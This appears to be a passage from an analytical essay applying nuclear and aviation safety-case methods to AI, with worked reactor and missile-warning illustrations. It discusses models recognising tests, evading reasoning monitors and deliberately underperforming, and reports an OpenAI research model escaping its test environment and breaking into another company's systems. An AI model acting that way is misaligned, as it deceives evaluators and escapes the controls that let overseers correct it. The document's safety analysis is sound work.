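Touzet and colleagues studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five require firm guarantees against events that society will not accept and estimate probabilities for the rest. They want AI regulation to do the same.

The guarantees are difficult to apply to AI. Engineers design a relay piece by piece, so they can explain why it opens. Developers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs improve, and they have no comparable explanation for its behavior. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI whose safety can be proved mathematically.

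In some uses, equipment outside the AI can provide the safety guarantee. A mechanical stop could keep a cooling valve at least half open whatever an AI commanded, while tests measured how often the AI wasted energy or wore out the equipment. This only works if every seriously harmful action has to pass through a few pieces of equipment, so it would not work for an AI adviser whose words can influence any decision.

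#### Strategies without probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier argue that designers can do a great deal without knowing the odds. In a conventional risk calculation, the total yearly risk is

R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

where f is how often each harmful event happens in a year and c is the harm it does. For language models, Gutfraind and Bier consider the list of events too incomplete and the frequencies too uncertain for this to be practical, particularly when attackers adapt.

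They recommend choosing from a catalogue of more than 100 strategies used in engineering, medicine and other fields. Nuclear plants already use some of these, such as wide safety margins, separation, layered defences and parts designed to fail first. Gutfraind had earlier helped apply the catalogue to a system that answered questions from a collection of documents but sometimes made things up. In that study, 15% of the strategies were rated highly promising and new to the project, and the engineers had already used or considered another 31%.

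These figures suggest that the catalogue is a useful source of ideas, but they do not show how much safer the system became, and the researchers were judging their own method. The larger difficulty is that, without probabilities, a designer cannot show that three barriers are enough or that a fourth is worth adding. Gutfraind and Bier accept that designers should move towards probabilities as data accumulate. Reactor engineers did much the same. They used defence in depth for years before they could calculate what it achieved.

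### When a model can recognize a test

A relay responds to a technician's test signal the same way it responds to a real emergency. A language model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial-looking scenario, and behave differently. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize tests "evaluation awareness." If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

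According to a summary by the commentator Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Its similar scores are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than the older model's.

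Mowshowitz goes further and argues that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume future Astra models will always recognize tests. The card doesn't establish that. According to Forkast, the evaluation company Apollo Research found test awareness in 41.1% of samples from the earlier GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length. The true share could be higher, because a model might recognize a test without showing it.

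There is evidence that models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. OpenAI has acknowledged that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher described an experiment in which models acted covertly more often after the experimenters removed the models' reasoning about being tested. When Anthropic suppressed such awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, bad behaviour increased in some cases. But Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement over them.

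A hypothetical example shows how much is lost. Suppose a model would misbehave in half of all test scenarios if it mistook them for real situations, but behaves well whenever it recognizes a test.

| Share of tests recognized | Chance of passing ten tests in a row |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 41% | About 1 in 33 |
| All | Certain |

Partial awareness makes testing much less efficient, and complete awareness makes it useless for finding this kind of misbehaviour. The middle row also depends on the model recognizing tests at random. If it mostly recognizes tests about catastrophes, those tests lose their value.

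This is a particular problem for nuclear uses, because nearly every accident an AI encountered would be a simulation. If a plant lost outside power once in 20 years and simulated this 1,000 times a year, it would run 20,000 simulations for each real loss, so a model that treated every loss of power as a test would almost always be right.

In Anthropic's tests of ten models, more plausible scenarios reduced how often the models showed awareness of being tested. A controller that receives only temperatures and pressures also has fewer clues that it is being tested than a chatbot reading a story about a power plant, especially if engineers replay real plant data through the usual connections. Evaluation awareness is therefore a stronger objection to using general-purpose models than to using narrow ones.

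A perfect test score does not show that a model is reliable in situations the test left out. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI clarified that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The drop from 48% is still good evidence of improvement on that task.

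### Assuming the worst about a model

Tests cannot establish how a model will behave, so some engineers assume that it may try to cause harm and design the surrounding system to prevent that harm. Gutfraind and Bier write that, as language models become more capable, designers must increasingly treat them as potential adversaries. This approach applies worst-case planning to a model's intentions. Engineers can take it without believing that the model is hostile, just as they can design for a broken pipe without expecting the pipe to break.

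A faulty AI makes mistakes at more or less random times, so engineers can sometimes estimate how often a mistake will get past a separate guard by multiplying the AI's error rate by the guard's failure rate. A hostile AI's actions would not be random, so this estimate would mean little and the guard would have to be good enough on its own.

Designers still need to limit the abilities they assume an AI has. An AI with unlimited abilities would defeat any barrier, so assuming one would rule out every design without showing which was better. Reactor designers had the same problem with the worst case in WASH-740. It is more useful to assume the worst about a model's goals and estimate its abilities cautiously. The estimate needs a generous margin because a model might deliberately underperform when developers test it.

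It is possible to carry the suspicion too far. Navaie warns that a passed test may itself be evidence of deception. Suppose one model in ten has harmful aims. A well-behaved model passes a test 95% of the time, and a harmful one that recognizes every test passes 99% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is harmful is

(1/10 × 99%) / (1/10 × 99% + 9/10 × 95%) ≈ 10.4%

compared with 10% before. The pass shows almost nothing, which is bad enough, but it is hardly evidence of deception. If harmful models passed only 20% of the time, a pass would reduce the chance to about 2.3%. Anyone who treats both passes and failures as signs of danger has stopped learning from tests.

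Assuming the worst is most reasonable when the AI could do irreversible harm, nobody could correct it in time, and people would lose little by limiting it. An AI that controls reactor power could meet all three conditions, the last because conventional controllers already do that job well. The assumption is too pessimistic for a document assistant if engineers check its answers against the originals. Treating that assistant as hostile would take up effort that the plant could use to address real hazards.

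Distrusting an AI can be dangerous when inaction causes harm. If officers dismissed every alarm from an AI because it might be deceiving them, they would also dismiss a correct warning that a plant was losing its cooling water. They should check such a warning with separate instruments.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Many researchers doubt that nuclear history has much to teach people who govern AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, on subjects from early nuclear research and arms races to treaties and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of its development, the technology changes quickly and unpredictably,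 and people disagree about how dangerous it is.

Hatz replies that comparing the two fields can be useful even where they differ. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing a problem and examples of failed policies, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

The reply is sound, but it justifies the analogy only as a way of thinking, not as proof. A regulator who learns that a nuclear method does not work for AI still has to find another one, and a developer cannot support a safety claim by saying that reactors also use defence in depth.

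Most of this argument is about treaties, inspections and rivalry between governments, and the critics' points carry different weight in engineering. The difficulty of detecting AI matters a great deal to an arms inspector but very little to a plant owner who has bought it. Rapid change undermines a fixed design only if the owner installs the changes. AI's wide range of uses is the most serious difficulty because designers can't list the worst case, but an owner can reduce this problem by giving the AI one job and connecting it only to the equipment that job requires.

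## Judging a safety case for an AI in control of a dangerous function

An owner who gives an AI one narrow job still has to convince someone else that the AI is safe enough to do it. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other industries do this with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organized, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for the particular setting where people will use it.

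The definition includes the setting because the hazards come from what the system is connected to. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. By the same reasoning, a reviewer can approve one version of a language model for one task in one plant, but not for nuclear use in general.

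### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "this AI will cause a radioactive release less than once in a million years". An argument divides the claim into smaller ones until test results, wiring diagrams or operating records can support each one directly. Together, the smaller claims have to guarantee the original one. An AI that seldom sends an unsafe command and a shutdown circuit that seldom fails do not guarantee that accidents are rare, because the two might fail together. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim, with its own evidence, that their failures are independent.

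Evidence often supports a weaker claim than the owner wants to make. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what someone measured from what the measurement is supposed to show. Suppose the AI ran for 1,000 simulated days without an unsafe command. To conclude that it will behave equally well in the plant, the owner also has to argue that the simulator resembles the plant. Reviewers should also ask whether the evidence fits the opposite claim. For example, an unsafe model that recognizes tests could also get a perfect test score.

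The last part of a safety case is a record of doubts, which Bloomfield and Rushby call defeaters. Anyone can attach a doubt to any claim, step of the argument or piece of evidence. An engineer might write that the AI and the shutdown circuit read the same temperature sensor. Somebody must refute the doubt, or the owner must openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted doubts stay on file, so later reviewers can see whether anyone has already considered theirs. Bloomfield and Rushby also see a use for counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. Counter-cases are probably worth the effort for a dangerous function, since the people who write a safety case usually want approval.

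A finished case should support separate judgements of how safe the system is and how confident the reviewer can be in that answer. A reviewer who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in 20.

### What a reviewer asks

Bloomfield and Rushby ask what the system is, how good it has to be, how the danger should affect the way engineers build it, and how much anyone should trust it. For an AI with a dangerous function, a reviewer can make these questions more specific:

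1. What is the AI connected to, and who acts on its output?
2. What is the worst harm it could cause, and how often is that tolerable?
3. If its output is wrong, what prevents the harm, and is there enough time?
4. Could the cause of the wrong output also defeat that protection?
5. What evidence supports each number, and do the test conditions match real ones?
6. What would the owner lose by doing without the AI?
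7. Which changes or events would end the approval?

This order saves the reviewer work. For example, if nothing else can prevent the harm, the AI has to be almost perfect, and the reviewer can go straight to asking whether anyone could prove that it is. The next two cases are illustrations with invented systems and figures.

### Illustration: an AI that adjusts a small reactor's power

An AI moves one control rod to keep a small reactor's power steady, and it has no connection to the cooling system. If the power or temperature passes a limit, a separate circuit, the trip, shuts the reactor down and keeps the cooling running. A containment structure surrounds the reactor.

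The owner assumes that the AI sends one unsafe command a year, that the trip fails once in 10,000 demands, and that the containment fails in one accident out of 100. Assume too that an unsafe command always damages the fuel if the trip fails. The frequency of a release is then

1 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per year

This is ten times better than the NRC's benchmark for large early releases, even though the AI is assumed to make a dangerous mistake every year. The trip and the containment provide nearly all the protection, so the owner needs only modest evidence about the AI. By the rule of three, three years of realistic operation without an unsafe command would support the assumed rate.

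Now suppose that 1% of unsafe commands also disable the trip. The trip then fails in

1% + 99% × 1/10,000 ≈ 1.01%

of cases, and the frequency of a release becomes

1 × 1.01% × 1/100 ≈ 1/9,900 per year

or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times worse than before and ten times over the benchmark. A better trip of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared failures now account for 99% of the total.

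The AI and the trip could fail together in several ordinary ways. They might rely on the same faulty sensor. An AI on the same network as the trip might change the trip's settings or flood it with data. An AI that also plans maintenance might postpone the trip's tests.

Operating experience cannot rule out that an unsafe command from the AI would also disable the trip. To show that fewer than one unsafe command in 10,000 does so, the owner would need to observe about 30,000 of them, which would take 30,000 years at one a year. Engineers can instead send bad commands to a copy of the equipment. At one a minute, 30,000 commands take about three weeks. The AI doesn't need to take part, so it doesn't matter whether it can recognize a test. But engineers will send only the commands they think of, so physical evidence is stronger: separate sensors, separate maintenance, and no cable through which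 the AI could send anything to the trip.

Suppose this evidence makes the reviewer 95% confident that the trip is independent, and that otherwise the 1% figure applies. Then

95% × 1/1,000,000 + 5% × 1/9,900 ≈ 1/167,000

which still meets the benchmark for releases. It is not good enough for the reactor itself, though, because the containment does nothing to save the fuel. Without the factor of 1/100, the same sum gives fuel damage about once in 1,700 years, well short of the NRC's core damage benchmark of once in 10,000. If a mechanical stop on the rod made nine out of ten unsafe commands harmless, the interval would lengthen to about 17,000 years. Even then the AI would use up 60% of the benchmark, leaving 40% for pipe breaks, fires and everything else.

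These calculations assume that unsafe commands are accidents. A hostile AI could send one every hour, so the trip would face 8,760 demands a year and would more likely than not fail at least once in that time. A simple relay solves most of this problem if it disconnects the AI whenever the trip operates and only a person who has investigated the cause can reconnect it. Each reconnection gives the AI one chance in 10,000 of getting an unsafe command past the trip.

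On these figures, the AI could be a controller with fixed limits. It should move only the one rod, with the mechanical stop and the relay in place, and should have no access to the trip, the cooling or the maintenance schedule. Before it takes control, a conventional controller should run the reactor for a period while engineers compare the AI's suggestions with what the controller did. An owner who cannot show that the trip is separate should use the AI only as an adviser. The owner might also reasonably decide not to use the AI at all, since conventional controllers already hold power steady.

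### Illustration: an AI that screens missile warnings

An AI examines satellite data, judges whether each bright spot is an attacking missile, and passes those it judges to be missiles to a duty officer. The officer sees the AI's conclusion and the same satellite data. The developer claims that the AI makes one error in a million events.

No trip or containment exists here, because nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch or confine its explosion. The officer is not a reliable barrier either, because the role lacks two of the conditions for useful human control, independent information and enough time. If sunlight on clouds misleads the AI, it can mislead the officer too. In the reactor, two other protections reduced the risk from the AI's mistakes by a factor of a million. Here nothing reliably reduces that risk, so the whole argument depends on the AI's own error rate.

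By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million error-free trials. A single error would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million. If the satellites report ten events a day that need a judgement, 3 million trials will take more than 800 years.

A simulator could run that many trials quickly, but the trials also have to be representative, and nobody has a recording of a nuclear missile attack. A program that always reported "no attack" would never have been wrong in real service, so historical data can test only for false alarms. Simulated attacks can test whether the AI recognizes the attacks its designers imagined.

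Even an error rate of one in a million might be too high. At ten events a day, that is one error about every 274 years. If the error is a false report of an attack, leaders could believe no more than one such report in about 730 without exceeding Hellman's tolerable rate of one all-out war in 200,000 years. The three false warnings that officers caught between 1979 and 1983 are far too few to show that leaders are that reliable.

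A supporter of the AI could answer that today's officers and software have not passed 3 million trials either. The objection is fair, and showing an improvement takes less evidence than proving near-perfection. If the present software raised a false alarm once in 10,000 events, about 30,000 error-free trials would show that the AI was at least as good at avoiding false alarms, but would show nothing about missed attacks. Engineers have also had decades to learn how the older equipment fails.

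On this evidence, the AI should have no role in judging live warnings. Letting it filter them would be worse, because the officer would never see what it discarded. It could still look for failing chips, or for training data in the live system, when there is no alarm and engineers can inspect the equipment.

An independent radar would be worth buying even without the AI, and it would also reduce the number of trials the AI needs. If the AI never handled the radar's data, and the radar exposed 99 out of 100 false alarms before leaders had to act, the AI could be wrong once in 10,000 events and the combined rate of undetected false alarms would still be one in a million. The developer would then need 30,000 trials instead of 3 million, and the AI could perhaps serve as an adviser on false alarms.

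### Keeping an approval valid

A safety case describes a system as it was on the day of the review. US plant owners may make some changes without asking the NRC, but only after checking, among other things, that the change will not raise the frequency of an accident more than minimally. Engineers can make this check for a new valve because they can trace its effects. Nobody can do that for a new version of a language model, so the owner should treat it as a new system and restart the count of trials. The way updates reach the plant needs checking too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in July 2024.

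Near misses are a check on the numbers in the safety case. If the reactor AI sends an average of one unsafe command a year, the chance of four or more in the same year is only about 2%, so the approval could include a condition that a fourth in one year suspends it. A single disabled trip should end the approval immediately, because by the owner's figures that would happen only about once in 10,000 years. Owners have to set these limits beforehand, since people get used to warning signs.

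#### Davis-Besse

There was plenty of warning about the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001, workers at another plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the reactor vessel's lid. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant, but they agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002. A few weeks after the shutdown, workers found the hole that corrosion had made in the lid.

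Acid had been leaking for years. Rust and boric acid clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors, so workers changed them more often. The NRC later estimated that, because of the damage, the plant had a 6 in 1,000 chance of a core meltdown during its last year of operation, 60 times the benchmark. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the decision to wait was largely driven by a wish to spare the company expense.

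If a plant reset its trip after each unsafe command from the AI and kept running, it would repeat what Davis-Besse did with the filters. The NRC's part in the delay is also a reason to set the stopping conditions in advance, in the approval, so that nobody has to build the case for a costly shutdown when one is needed.

#### Minot

In 2007, a bomber flew six nuclear-armed missiles from Minot to Louisiana after crews collected the wrong missiles from a storage building. The people who collected, towed, loaded and flew them were all supposed to check for nuclear warheads. A member of the bomber's crew checked only the side of the aircraft that held the unarmed missiles. If four checks each missed one mistake in 100 and failed independently, all four would miss the same mistake once in 100 million. The checks were probably far from independent, because people tend to check less carefully when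 they expect an earlier crew to have done its job.

A written procedure is weak evidence that anyone follows it. To test whether operators check an AI's advice, a reviewer can insert a wrong recommendation and see who notices. This is safe in a simulator, but in a live warning system it could cause a false alarm like the one in 1979, which began with training data.

#### Fail-safe reviews

Some weaknesses produce no near miss, or none that anyone reports. The United States has therefore occasionally ordered a fail-safe review, in which outsiders examine the whole system for ways that nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led one and reported its findings in 1992, and the Navy later put coded locks on its submarine missiles. In its defence law for 2022, Congress required another review, covering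 the weapons, the command system and the attack-warning sensors.

Such reviews cover the warning sensors and the people who interpret them, which the Walske criteria do not. But the government has published little about either review, so the public cannot tell which faults the reviewers found or how many remain. Thirty years is also a long gap between reviews. A warning system that used AI would need a review after every major change, and probably every year or two even without one.

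### OpenAI's safety cases and halt system

AI companies have begun to borrow these methods for their own research. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, cited the incident as one of two developments behind the company's tighter safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

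OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company applies defence in depth at each stage of a model's life. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) gives a detailed account. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When staff start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, automatic filters and monitoring. For public release, OpenAI adds outside testing of the most capable models and investigates misuse. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

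OpenAI answers several of a reviewer's questions. It specifies what a model can reach at each stage and what should stop it, and it tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. But it doesn't seem to specify a tolerated failure rate. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. This definition gives the severity of the harm but no acceptable frequency, so a reviewer can't calculate whether three layers of isolation are enough.

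The halt system resembles a reactor trip more closely. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that each job needs permission for every request for more model output. If someone has marked the job as stopped, or if Control Room has broken down, the request is refused. This is a fail-safe design, like control rods that fall when the current stops. Control Room covers all research jobs on frontier models, while OpenAI has separate arrangements for its public services.

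Thirty-five seconds is only the last part of the delay. On September 20 a model in training gained limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocks. A faster switch would have saved little of that time if people still took hours to decide. Monitors can now pause a job themselves, which should help more if they detect the problem.

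A halt system like this would not be enough for the reactor AI, and the plant would still need its own trip. Stopping a research job usually leaves it in a safe state, but a reactor still needs cooling after its controller stops. At Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds, so a 35-second halt could have come too late.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

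OpenAI's own safety advisory group can examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. The Drell panel saw a conflict of interest when the military services that would use nuclear weapons dominated the safety reviews of those weapons. A company that reviews its own models has a similar conflict.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have started to give outsiders internal access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who see only the finished model come too late, because the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. The argument is persuasive, although Apollo Research sells such evaluations and so has an interest in the conclusion.

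Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, would get access similar to an employee's and publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

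OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

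Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic and with the inspectors the NRC places at power plants.

| | Access | Duration | Reports | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Ongoing, by Anthropic's pledge | Public, with some redactions | None announced |
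| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Limited by agreed rules | Four months | Public, including the limits on its work | None announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment tests | Six weeks | Public | None announced |
| NRC resident inspectors | The whole plant | Permanent | Public, except security matters | The NRC can order a shutdown |

Apollo Research's right to explain the limits of its evaluation is valuable because, when evaluators find nothing wrong, readers need to know whether they checked everything or only a small part. Six weeks may be enough to judge a set of tests, but it is too short to see how a company behaves when safety delays a product.

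Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This second objection is stronger, because METR could replace staff who have conflicts of interest, but it cannot give itself the power to stop a training run. Published criticism can still embarrass a company into acting, so the arrangement is useful, but it is weaker than regulation.

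Access and legal power do not guarantee a good result either. NRC inspectors worked at Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the reactor lid, and the agency could have closed the plant. For the reactor AI, the plant's regulator should have the power to withdraw approval. Evaluators with access to the AI's developer should report directly to that regulator, so that the developer cannot edit their findings before the regulator reads them.
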